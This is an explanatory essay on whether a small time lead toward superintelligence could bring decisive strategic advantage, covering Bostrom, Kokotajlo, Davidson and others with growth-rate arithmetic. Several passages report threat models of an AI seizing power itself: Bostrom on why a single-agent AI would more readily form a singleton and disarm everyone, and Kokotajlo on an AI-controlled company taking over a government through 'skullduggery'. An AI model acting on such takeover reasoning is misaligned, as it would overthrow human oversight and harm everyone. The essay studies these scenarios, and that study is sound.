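# Decisive advantage from a small lead in reaching superintelligence

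## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. According to one long-running argument, whoever reaches it first, even by a few months, could gain enough power to dominate everyone else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the argument most fully in *Superintelligence* (2014), and AI companies and policy analysts now plan around versions of it.

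Suppose one AI project is always three months behind another, so that whatever the leader's system can do in January, the follower's can do in April. While AI improves slowly, the gap matters little, because the leader's product is only slightly better and customers can get the same thing from the follower three months later. Then AI systems take over AI research, and between January and April the leader's system goes from the level of a good human researcher to superintelligence. The follower's system only reaches the level of a good human researcher in April and won't be superintelligent until July. In those three months, the leader breaks into the follower's computers to halt its work and designs weapons that no army can defend against, so that by July nobody can refuse the leader's terms.

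The *time lead* is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's present level, and in this story it was never more than three months. The *capability gap* is how much more the leader can do than the follower at a given moment. A three-month time lead produced almost no capability gap while AI improved slowly, but an enormous one by April. If one country is said to be "six months ahead" in AI, that is its time lead, and we can't infer the capability gap without knowing how fast AI is improving. The *window* is the period, April to July here, when the leader has a large capability gap and can use it before the follower catches up. Leader and follower may be companies, countries or, in some versions, AI systems acting for themselves.

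The word "diffusion" also causes confusion, because writers on AI use it for two processes. In *spread to rivals*, others gain a leader's advances through trade, publication, copying, theft or independent discovery. In *uptake*, an economy or army puts a new technology to practical use. Slow spread to rivals helps the leader by keeping the follower behind, but slow uptake hurts the leader, since an invention that takes three years to reach the troops is no use in a three-month window. A forecast that AI will diffuse slowly could therefore count for the argument or against it. *2028* (2026) is a policy paper on competition between the United States and China from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its claim that new military AI capabilities "will not diffuse slowly" is about uptake, since the reason it gives is that a government could field them in "weeks, not years".

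### Good's explosion

The oldest part of the argument comes from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The term now covers any accelerating AI progress caused by AI improving AI. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition Bostrom includes when he quotes the passage.

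That passage doesn't describe a race, but Good had considered one three years earlier. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) supposed that America and Russia might build the first two machines. He guessed that the machines would hold a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to connect themselves into one. Good did want a single machine in the end, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict, but in his scenario it forms by merger, without either country defeating the other.

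### Bostrom's chapter on decisive strategic advantage

Half a century after Good, Bostrom asked whether an intelligence explosion would put one project so far ahead that it could dictate the future. He calls such a lead a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning technological and other superiority sufficient for complete world domination. A project can have this advantage without using it. The advantage is also relative to the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have sufficed to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not suffice today.

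If the holder uses the advantage to suppress all competitors, the result is a *singleton*, a single agency that makes decisions at the top level of world order and can solve global coordination problems. In Bostrom's usage, a singleton could be a tyranny, a dominant AI, a world democracy, or even a set of global norms strong enough to be self-enforcing.

Much of the chapter depends on the length of the *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence. Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days (in the next chapter, "fast" also includes weeks). If a follower is six months behind, the leader would finish a week-long takeoff before the follower started, but the follower would stay close behind throughout a thirty-year takeoff. Based on past technology races,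 Bostrom expected time leads of a few months to a few years. That is about the length of a moderate takeoff, so in a moderate takeoff the leader might or might not finish before the follower starts.

One might think that two projects in takeoff at the same time must at least be close. Bostrom denies this, on the ground that a takeoff may start slowly and then speed up. The turning point is the *crossover*, beyond which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work and no longer from other people's. Suppose the whole takeoff takes a year, nine months to reach the crossover and three more to finish, and suppose the leader starts six months before the follower:

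| Month | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | reaches human level | still below human level |
| 6 | three months short of the crossover | reaches human level |
| 9 | reaches the crossover | six months short of the crossover |
| 12 | reaches superintelligence | three months short of the crossover |
| 15 | superintelligent for three months | reaches the crossover |
| 18 | superintelligent for six months | reaches superintelligence |

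The follower is also in takeoff for half of the leader's takeoff, but it has not begun the fast part when the leader finishes. (Bostrom defines the finish as an intelligence vastly greater than that of all present humanity combined.) With a three-month lead on the same timetable, the follower would be exactly at the crossover when the leader finished, and the window would be three months rather than the six months from a six-month lead.

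Bostrom concludes that the leader in this example would have a decisive strategic advantage and could disable the competing project. The arithmetic establishes only a large capability gap, and Bostrom has to argue separately, in the following chapter, that a gap of that size would bring control of the world. The early months also pose a difficulty. Katja Grace (2014) observed in *Superintelligence 7*, the notes for an online reading group on the book, that before the crossover most of the leader's improvement comes from the rest of the world. This suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast in that period.

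Bostrom grants that rivals can narrow the lead by copying the leader's advances. But a follower that is too far behind may be unable to understand those advances or run them on its older equipment. A leader far enough ahead might also stop leaks of information and sabotage its rivals. If the leader is itself an AI system, it has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire or bribe.

The holder of a decisive advantage might not use it. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years after 1945 and did not try to rule the world. Bostrom lists several things that restrain people from doing so: they fear losing what they already have, accept moral limits, cannot foresee the outcome of an unprecedented act, and are deterred by the cost. They also have reason to distrust each other. If sixty people in a group of a hundred can seize power and shut out the rest, then thirty-five of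 the sixty can do the same to the other twenty-five, so each of the hundred has a reason to keep the existing rules. An AI that is a single agent has no fellow conspirators to distrust. It may also see its prospects more clearly, and a great enough technological lead might let it disarm everyone without killing anyone. For these reasons Bostrom thinks a power with superintelligence would be more likely to form a singleton than earlier powers were. The reasoning is strongest for an AI acting on its own account, because a government with an obedient AI still has ministers and generals who may not trust one another.

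### The six premises

Bostrom's chapter and the versions that came after it depend on six premises.

1. Automated AI research makes AI progress very fast.
2. When progress is that fast, a short time lead means a large capability gap.
3. Rivals cannot close the gap in time, whether by copying, theft, independent discovery or the purchase of more *compute*, the computing power available to train, run and experiment on AI.
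4. The leader can turn its capability into economic or military power within the window.
5. Existing powers, including states with nuclear weapons, cannot deter or stop the leader.
6. The holder of the advantage is able and willing to act on it.

The argument needs all six claims to be true. If the six were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the conclusion would have a probability of about 26%. They are not independent, however, because an abrupt takeoff would make several of them more likely at once.

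Very fast automated research is what would make a takeoff abrupt. In an abrupt takeoff, a short lead becomes a large gap in capability, more or less by definition. The gap is also harder for rivals to close, since they have less time to notice, steal or copy anything before the leader has finished. An abrupt takeoff only partly helps the leader gain economic or military power. It gives the leader a far better designer of weapons and factories but no extra time to build them, because a follower three months behind is still three months behind. Bostrom concedes that growth that depends on physical construction takes longer than growth in software.

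An abrupt takeoff gives little support to the premise that existing powers cannot stop the leader. Surprise might keep other governments from intervening early, but they would still have their missiles. An abrupt takeoff also gives no support to the last premise, because we cannot infer from how quickly an AI became superintelligent whether its owners can control it or what they want to do with it.

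Critics have often disputed the speed of progress and left the rest of the argument unchallenged. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) restated Bostrom's case as a series of propositions, the first of which says that a system with sufficient intelligence relative to others will have a decisive strategic advantage. Benthall provisionally accepted this proposition and argued against an intelligence explosion. If improvements get harder to find in proportion to the system's intelligence, growth becomes linear rather than explosive. Benthall was wrong to say that Bostrom overlooks rising difficulty, since Bostrom discusses diminishing returns in *Superintelligence* and expects other factors to outweigh them. But the mathematical point is correct, and whether difficulty rises that steeply is an empirical question. The proposition that Benthall accepted contains everything in the last three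 premises of the list, which could fail even if the explosion happened as predicted.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised a broader doubt in a guest contribution to Grace's notes. He wrote that a small group with a new technology normally sells or leases it, and that the rest of the world, which is much larger, overtakes the group anyway. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everybody else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. A project spending $100 billion would need a hundredfold jump, since either combination comes to $10 trillion.

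Grace added that an AI could outperform all of humanity and still give nobody a strategic advantage, if its copies worked for many different owners. The leader may even prefer to share it. In Grace's example, a lone inventor of writing should probably not have hoarded it to seek power alone. So the premise that rivals cannot close the gap includes the assumption that the leader keeps its best system off the market.

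### The argument in 2026

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts AI experts' public statements by what the experts expect advanced AI to do. Adherents of the "dominance doctrine" accept the chain from automated research to military supremacy, and they assume that the people who build superintelligence will keep control of it. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" mostly agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but they reject the assumption of control and expect the AI itself to gain the decisive advantage. Adherents of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without producing any weapon that lets one actor prevail over all the others.

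The same argument can support contrary advice, and some people use it to justify racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of a 2024 essay series, that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage. Anthropic wants the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028, and expects an advantage in compute to grow into a durable one as AI models help to build their successors. Its claim is still weaker than Bostrom's, because a lead can be durable without being decisive. Anthropic also warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has conclusively won.

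Others draw on the same premises to warn of takeover. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that listed AI itself seizing power among the plausible disasters, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he also ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. Fast progress, the first premise, can also be a reason to slow down. Amodei (2026) treats it as one in *We Must Pace the Frontier* because he worries that safety work cannot keep up. A paper from the research organisation RAND, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, advises the United States to spend money now on keeping its options open instead of committing to one course, because so much about the coming takeoff is unknown.

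The debate teacher Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, complained that Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it. Bauschard asked, "How does a marginal advantage on a frontier model become military domination?" and why the account left out manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics. Bauschard also asked why, if AI does become powerful enough to override all of those, anyone should assume that the United States will still control it.

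## How a lead in time becomes a gap in capability

According to the second premise, a short time lead means a large capability gap when progress is very fast. Much of this is arithmetic. If the leader's capability at time t is A(t), and the follower goes through exactly the same development L months later, then the follower's capability at time t is A(t−L). The capability gap, as a ratio, is A(t)/A(t−L), which is the factor by which the leader has improved over the last L months. If the leader's capability has doubled three times in that period, the leader is now 8 times as capable as the follower.

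The simplest case is exponential growth, in which capability doubles in a fixed time D. A leader that is L months ahead is L/D doublings ahead, so it is 2^(L/D) times as capable as its follower. For a three-month lead, this ratio is about 1.2 if capability doubles every year, 8 if it doubles every month, and about 8,000 if it doubles every week. The ratio stays constant as long as D does, so a leader that is 1.2 times as capable as its follower today will still be 1.2 times as capable in ten years. For the ratio to grow, progress has to speed up so that D gets shorter.

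### Growth that keeps speeding up

An intelligence explosion is supposed to supply that speed-up. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, describes a fast takeoff mathematically as growth whose rate itself rises over time. The standard example is hyperbolic growth. In exponential growth, capability rises by the same percentage each month. Suppose instead that AI does the research, and that an AI twice as capable improves by twice the percentage each month. The rate of improvement is then proportional to the square of capability:

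dA/dt = A²/C, which has the solution A(t) = C/(T−t).

C is a constant that sets the scale, and T is the date at which the formula gives infinity. The reciprocal of capability, 1/A, falls by the same amount every month until it hits zero at T, so capability doubles each time the remaining time halves. With a year to go, the next doubling takes six months, and with a month to go it takes about two weeks.

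For a follower L months behind on this curve, the ratio works out as 1 + L/(T−t). A three-month lead gives the following gaps under the two kinds of growth:

| Growth | Time to next doubling | Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling yearly | 1 year | 1.2 |
| Exponential, doubling monthly | 1 month | 8 |
| Exponential, doubling weekly | 1 week | about 8,000 |
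| Hyperbolic, a year before T | 6 months | 1.25 |
| Hyperbolic, a month before T | about 2 weeks | 4 |
| Hyperbolic, three days before T | 1.5 days | 31 |

In the last row, three days before T, capability is doubling every day and a half, far faster than weekly, yet the gap is 31 rather than thousands because most of the previous three months were slow. The gap depends on how many doublings the leader has made during its whole time lead, and a few days of very fast growth add only a few doublings. The hyperbolic leader does eventually get 8,000 times ahead, but only 16 minutes before T. By the same reasoning, a burst of progress that ends after four doublings can't multiply anyone's advantage by more than 16, however long the time lead.

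No real quantity can follow the hyperbolic curve all the way to T, because it would have to become infinite. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) is the best-known attempt to extrapolate such a curve. It fitted one to about two thousand years of population estimates and found that the number of people would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. According to *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, and the stated margin of error was five and a half years either way. The date passed last month, and the world has just over 8 billion people. With the constant used in *Doomsday*, the formula gives 180 billion a year before T.

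The formula's projections were fairly accurate for three decades and began to falter around 1993, the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the curve with modern data and found that hyperbolic growth described the years from 1700 to 2000, with T at 2030. After 2000 the data bend away from the curve, and Yakovenko now expects population to peak at about 8.2 billion instead of reaching a singularity. A forecaster could not have predicted the timing of the bend from the first three centuries of the fit. The population biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that it came because people chose to have fewer children, which the formula does not account for.

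An AI that improves itself could likewise run short of chips, electricity or better algorithms well before T. The leader can still gain a decisive advantage if growth follows the formula for long enough before that happens. If growth stops a month before T, a three-month lead produces at most a fourfold gap. If it stops three days before T, the gap reaches 31-fold.

### What the ratio measures

The algebra requires a scale on which twice the number means twice as capable, and nobody has one for intelligence. Researchers often use *effective compute* instead, which counts an improvement in algorithms as if it were extra computing power. For example, a project that finds a way to train the same model with half the chips has doubled its effective compute.

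In comments on his post *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson estimated the effect of a six-month lead in an intelligence explosion as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, a scenario about superintelligence by Daniel Kokotajlo and others. He put the gap at about six orders of magnitude in effective compute, or a factor of a million, which means 20 doublings, one every nine days. He thought this might be roughly equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, who also think four times faster and are much smarter, by perhaps twice the difference between a median and a top expert.

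A millionfold lead in effective compute amounts to a few thousand times the research labour, plus a jump in quality that has no obvious measure. Davidson considered this a much bigger advantage than the United States had over China in the last seventy years. But the ratio alone doesn't determine whether the leader can defeat anyone, because a project that far ahead could still have to wait for a factory.

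### How long the window lasts

Faster progress widens the gap in capability but doesn't give the leader more time. The follower's AI can do in L months whatever the leader's AI can do today. Suppose AI at a certain level can break into any computer that a weaker AI protects, and can also keep intruders out. The leader then has L months to break in, whether capability doubles every year or every week.

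As long as growth continues, the follower never catches up, because by the time it reaches the leader's old level the leader has moved on. A leader whose capability doubles every week stays 8,000 times ahead of a follower three months behind. Whether the leader's window also stays open depends on what the follower needs to be safe. If it has to match the leader, it will never be safe. But if some fixed level of AI is enough to protect its computers and keep its weapons working, the leader has only L months to stop it from reaching that level.

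If capability levels off, the gap eventually closes. For example, suppose the leader is thirteen weeks ahead, and capability doubles weekly for half a year and then reaches a limit. When the leader reaches the limit, it is about 8,000 times as capable as the follower. The follower keeps doubling, so the ratio falls to about 4,000 after one week and 2,000 after two, and the two are equal after thirteen. A leader that needs a hundredfold advantage to carry out its plans has a little over six weeks left when it reaches the limit, about half of its time lead.

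The leader therefore has to use its advantage quickly, stop the follower from reaching the same point, or make progress that the follower cannot repeat as quickly. Bostrom's leader stops the follower by disabling its project. The third option changes the time lead itself, which the formulas hold fixed. The lead grows by a month if the follower needs four months for progress that took the leader three, and shrinks by a month if the follower needs only two. A follower might well be faster, since it knows that the leader's goal is possible and may have seen some of the methods. It might also be slower, if the leader bought up the chips or persuaded the government to restrict competitors.

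### Kokotajlo's case for a decisive lead in a slow takeoff

The formulas seem to imply that a leader can dominate only in a very abrupt takeoff. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a leader might also dominate in a gradual one. For the sake of argument, he accepted Paul Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Such a takeoff would last years or a couple of decades, which makes it moderate or slow by Bostrom's definitions. People who expected such a future usually concluded that no project could get a decisive advantage, because it would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project or AI could get one at 30% or more.

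He thought that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the most powerful country could have conquered the whole world as it was thirty years earlier. He made such comparisons using chess's Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means about a 90% chance of winning. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have rated some 400 points above the whole world of 1910. If a thirty-year lead was decisive then, and technology starts to advance 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be decisive. Leads of that length are fairly common between technology projects.

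He then had to explain how one project could get so far ahead of everyone without inventing more than all the others combined. In his model, a project can publish or hoard each innovation it makes, and every project can use its own hoard plus everything anyone has published. The project with the largest hoard therefore has the most innovations to use, even if the others together invent far more. It also innovates slightly faster than its nearest rival, so its hoard grows faster.

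Kokotajlo did not expect leaks to deplete the leader's stock of secret inventions. Spies and talkative employees would still be humans in human institutions, and he saw no reason for them to pass on secrets 10 or 100 times faster than before. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. He also doubted that the leader would have to sell its inventions to stay solvent. DeepMind was then losing about a billion dollars a year, and its parent company kept funding it.

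In his illustration, the leading AI companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff. The leader starts one year ahead, and spying, sales and leaks cut this to six months. But by then, he wrote, six months bring as much progress as 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. These figures don't quite match his premise that progress would be 10 to 100 times as fast, which would make six months equal to 5 to 50 years. His figures require progress 30 to 300 times as fast. The argument also had a more serious problem.

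### Leads in ideas and leads in time

A few months after publishing, Kokotajlo realized that he had confused a lead counted in ideas with a lead counted in time. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (Kokotajlo, 2021), where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, he asked the discussion forum LessWrong not to include the original post in its review of 2019 posts. Commenters had attacked the claim that a leader could keep its lead for several years, but as far as he could tell, none of them had noticed this mistake.

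In his example, one project has hoarded 100 ideas and another has hoarded 10. If the second project gains 30 ideas a year, it needs three years to gain the 90 ideas that would bring it to the first project's present position. If everyone innovates ten times faster, the second project gains 300 ideas a year and needs only 0.3 years to gain the same 90 ideas. The leader's time lead shrinks by nine-tenths, even though it has lost no ideas and none have been stolen or leaked.

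This does not happen if every project relies entirely on its own ideas. Kokotajlo compared such projects to two identical cars that enter a motorway ramp three seconds apart. Suppose each accelerates by 3 metres per second every second until it reaches 30 metres per second. The first car is 13.5 metres up the ramp when the second starts, and 90 metres ahead once both are at full speed. The distance has grown almost sevenfold, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. The ratio A(t)/A(t−L) describes this situation, since the follower progresses just as the leader did L months earlier.

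But projects also learn from what others publish. Kokotajlo supposed that the leader finds 10% of its new ideas in-house and gets the other 90% from public sources. This is as if 90% of the first car's acceleration came from a wind that blows on both cars equally. The wind speeds up the second car at the same moment as the first, rather than three seconds later, and at the higher speed the second car covers the distance between them in less time.

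Suppose the leader again starts 90 ideas ahead, and after the speed-up it gains 300 ideas a year, of which 270 are public and 30 are its own. The follower gets the same 270 and finds 20 more. After three years the leader is 120 ideas ahead, a third more than at the start. But the follower now gains 290 ideas a year and can cover 120 in five months. The lead has shrunk from three years to five months, even though the leader kept its own discoveries secret and made more of them than the follower did.

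The leader in the example was also never close to a decisive lead in ideas. Kokotajlo took a thirty-year lead to be decisive in the industrial era, which is 900 ideas at 30 a year. When everyone innovates ten times faster, 900 ideas take three years, so he was right that the decisive lead gets shorter in years. But the leader still needs a lead of 900 ideas, and it has 120. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a slow takeoff is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century. When a commenter asked whether the power to take over shouldn't depend on ideas, he answered that a model built that way would probably be better than his.

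The correction matters for fast takeoffs as well. If capability doubles every year, a leader three months ahead is 1.2 times as capable as the follower. If capability then starts to double every week, the gap depends on where the speed-up comes from. If each project's speed-up comes from its own AI, the follower's starts three months after the leader's, and by then the leader is about 8,000 times as capable. If the speed-up comes from something available to both, such as a published method or an AI for rent, both projects start doubling weekly on the same day. The leader is still 1.2 times as capable, and its time lead drops from three months to less than two days. Two forecasters could therefore agree about the initial lead and the speed of progress and still disagree about the gap by a factor of several thousand.

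Much therefore depends on how much of the leader's acceleration comes from resources that only it has. Before Bostrom's crossover, a good deal of the help comes from outsiders who publish their work or sell it to anyone, so the follower's lag should shrink. After the crossover, the AI mostly improves itself, and a leader that keeps its AI private has a source of progress that nobody else has. In Bostrom's twelve-month example, the follower stays exactly six months behind throughout. That is reasonable for the leader's three months after the crossover, but less so for the nine months before it, unless nearly all the help came from the leader's own staff.

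### What remained of the argument

Kokotajlo wrote that his original argument was wrong. He still believed a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive in a slow takeoff, if anyone could keep one, and that such leads were reasonably common at the start. He also thought research might be concentrated enough for his conclusion to hold anyway. He thought it would probably be enough for a single company to do 30% of the strategically relevant research at the beginning of a takeoff lasting several years.

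In the example above, a 30% share would mean the leader finds 90 of its 300 yearly ideas itself and takes 210 from public sources. If the follower still finds 20 of its own, the leader is 300 ideas, or about sixteen months, ahead after three years. That is a much longer lead than five months, but only a third of the 900 ideas needed to match the historical comparison. The example leaves out compounding, though. In Kokotajlo's model, a project innovates faster the more ideas it has, which would favour the leader over several years.

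Kokotajlo had also come to think that he and Christiano were partly discussing different scenarios. Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily, but didn't think a company could. Kokotajlo was imagining a company, probably one already under the control of its own AI, that would take over the government through lobbying, activism and "some skullduggery" rather than by going to war with the United States. It might not need to be thirty years ahead of anybody to do that.

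Some readers thought Kokotajlo had retracted too much. One argued that the flaw changed only the time margins and not the main claim, since a decisive advantage was still possible in a slow takeoff. Kokotajlo accepted that it was possible but replied that "the core argument of the essay has been overturned". The more widely a takeoff is spread among projects, the more strongly the automatic shrinking of time leads works against any one project. Kokotajlo's view seems the better one, because his original post was meant to show that a decisive lead was likely enough to worry about, not just that it was possible.

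Another commenter suggested that leaking and spying are largely social activities, so they might not speed up as much as technology does. A leader could then hoard a growing share of its ideas. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader, and said it had been part of his original reasoning, but he couldn't tell whether it would outweigh the shrinking. He predicted only that a decisive advantage is probably more likely this time than in earlier accelerations.

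A third objection was that capability isn't a single quantity. When researchers open up a new field, they find the easy improvements first, so progress comes in bursts, and different projects may be ahead in different fields. A project could have an overwhelming advantage in one important capability without being ahead overall. Kokotajlo thought taking over the world might require so many capabilities that the bursts would average out and leave the total fairly evenly spread. He wasn't sure of this, and the single curve A(t) can't show whether it's true.

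Objections to the 2019 post had been more about size and money. A project that refuses to sell its inventions earns less than rivals that sell theirs, and in a booming economy it could soon be unable to afford the research. One reader pointed out that the thirty-year figure came from great powers, which are already a large part of the world. A project spending a billion dollars a year is about 1/100,000 of the world economy and would presumably need a much longer lead.

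### How fast can a follower copy?

In August 2025, Kokotajlo and Davidson debated whether copying would speed up along with invention. Kokotajlo supposed that one country was making progress at 100 times the normal speed while engineers elsewhere took its products apart at ordinary human speed. By the time they had copied a product, he argued, it would be obsolete. Davidson asked why AI should speed up invention more than copying, since someone copying a product has the finished version as a clue.

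Kokotajlo and Davidson had different followers in mind. Kokotajlo had pictured human engineers competing against superintelligence, while Davidson had pictured both sides with AI of similar quality. Kokotajlo granted that in Davidson's case copying might accelerate almost as much as invention. A follower with AI six months behind would be somewhere in between. Using the *AI 2027* scenario, which he called his "extremely unconfident best guess", he estimated that the leader's AI would multiply the speed of research about 100 times more than AI from six months earlier. On those numbers, the leader gets almost all of its speed from its own AI and very little from the outside sources that supplied 90% of it in his retraction. But the numbers come from a scenario in which takeoff is very fast, so they aren't evidence that takeoff will be fast.

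Davidson conceded that a follower with the older AI might well copy too slowly to catch up. He was less sure that the follower would have to use the older AI. If two leading companies were about equally advanced, or if one company sold access to its model through many smaller firms, German manufacturers could rent the best AI available and use it to copy American inventions. Kokotajlo expected the leader to sell only its second-best AI.

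They also disagreed about what happens when capability levels off. Davidson pointed out that once software progress stops, everyone will soon have AI that is about equally good. If physical industry still has many years of expansion ahead, the followers may have time to catch up. Kokotajlo thought the leader would start building robots and factories while its software was still improving. A follower six months behind would eventually get AI that was nearly as good, but by then the leader would already have the factories.

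## Whether automated AI research speeds up enough to make small leads matter

A three-month lead matters little if AI capability doubles every year but a great deal if it doubles every week. The first premise is that automated research will take AI from slow progress to very fast progress. AI systems doing AI research find better algorithms, which let the same computers run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, and these find the next improvements sooner. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work than the last. Progress accelerates if the supply of research grows faster than this difficulty and fades if it grows more slowly, even when AI does all the work.

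### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom combined both forces in one equation, in which the rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals *optimisation power* (the effort that goes into improving the system) divided by *recalcitrance* (how hard the system is to improve). The equation is true by definition, as Grace remarked in *Superintelligence 6*, her notes on this chapter for the reading group, so the speed of a takeoff depends on how the two quantities change during it.

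Suppose AI does all the research, so that optimisation power is proportional to the AI's intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and growth is linear, which is the case Benthall described. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, growth is faster than exponential. The hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a fixed date, requires recalcitrance to halve every time intelligence doubles.

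Bostrom expected optimisation power, the effort put into improving the AI, to rise a great deal. Human-level AI would attract money and researchers, and after the crossover the AI itself would supply most of the effort. He also thought recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the AI, could fall. A project might be missing only one key insight, its AI might suddenly become able to read the whole internet, or the project might buy many more machines.

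Grace found this part of the case weak because a project that could gain so much from reading the internet or buying hardware would probably have done both before its AI reached human level. She was right about reading the internet, since developers have trained language models on internet text from the start. Gains of this sort also happen only once.

Her other doubt was about how close the crossover is. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, employees who spend half a percent of their working time on searches save 0.05% of it, and Google's next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is negligible because search is such a small part of the work. The same limit applies to AI that automates part of research. If it does half of the work instantly, people still need as long as before for the other half, so research goes at most twice as fast. To make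 researchers ten times as fast, AI has to remove nine-tenths of the time they spend.

### Returns to research

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) worked out when such a loop would accelerate. They asked whether better software alone could drive an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of computers. They used "software" to mean algorithms, training methods, data and the tools around a model.

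Their loop starts once AI can replace any remote researcher at a leading AI company. They argued that it would soon be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today, so progress would jump to a faster pace. Whether progress then kept accelerating would depend on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research on it doubles. Software doubles when the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

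Suppose r is 2. Total research then has to grow by only 41% to double the software. Each doubling takes 1.41 times as much research as the one before, but twice as many researchers are doing it, so it takes 0.71 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes a little over four and the third takes three. In theory, the software doubles infinitely many times in less than 21 months.

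Now suppose r is 0.5. Total research has to quadruple for the software to double. Each doubling takes four times as much research as the last, with only twice as many researchers, so it takes twice as long. The first takes six months, the second a year and the third two years. AI is still improving itself, but growth is linear.

The table adds some intermediate values, again with a first doubling of six months:

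| r | Fifth doubling takes | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) take |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 3.8 months | 3 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 1 year | 12 years |
| 0.5 | 8 years | about 500 years |

Writers on the subject usually treat r = 1 as the dividing line, because progress accelerates above it and slows down below it. For small leads, how far r is above 1 also matters. If a follower runs the same loop three months behind the leader, the leader is 32 times as capable as the follower when it completes its tenth doubling with r at 2, but only 2.6 times as capable with r at 1.2. Both cases are intelligence explosions, but in the second, a three-month lead gives little advantage even after a thousandfold improvement.

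To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compared how fast software had improved with how fast research effort had grown. In image recognition, for example, OpenAI researchers found that the best algorithms of 2017 needed one-eighteenth of the computing power needed for comparable results in 2012, which means efficiency had doubled about every 15 months. If research effort in the field took longer than that to double, r was above 1. After looking at several areas of AI and computer science, Eth and Davidson concluded that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown, so r is probably above 1.

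This method is rough. They used the number of human researchers as a proxy for research effort and warned that software progress is very hard to measure. Even a correct estimate would describe only the past. The easy improvements may run out, and r must eventually fall below 1 because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do.

### Experiments need computers

Researchers' computing power also grew during the years Eth and Davidson studied. If some of the progress came from bigger experiments, automated researchers on a fixed stock of chips will achieve less than the estimates of r suggest.

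Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, modelled this limit in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) by assuming that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so that research output is proportional to the square root of their product. Doubling the number of researchers then raises output by 41%, and doubling output takes four times as many researchers. If the stock of chips is fixed and experiments never need less computing power, the dividing line in Forethought's model moves up, so that software doublings get shorter only when r is above 2.

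But experiments may well come to need less compute. Eth and Davidson pointed out that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient. If doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many experiments as well as twice as many AI researchers, research output doubles after all, and the dividing line goes back to 1. Whether this happens depends largely on which experiments researchers need. Tests on small models take less compute as algorithms improve, but if an idea can only be tested in a training run that uses the whole data centre, researchers can't run more of those tests than before.

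Training time is the other obstacle Eth and Davidson considered. A new generation of AI can take months to train, and a loop can't double its software every six weeks if each round includes a three-month training run. They expected developers to shorten the runs as algorithms improved. Shorter runs would leave less of the efficiency gain for improving the model, because a developer can use a twofold gain to train the same model in half the time or a better model in the same time, but can't do both in full. Eth and Davidson thought these obstacles would slow progress but not necessarily prevent an explosion.

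### The case for gradual progress

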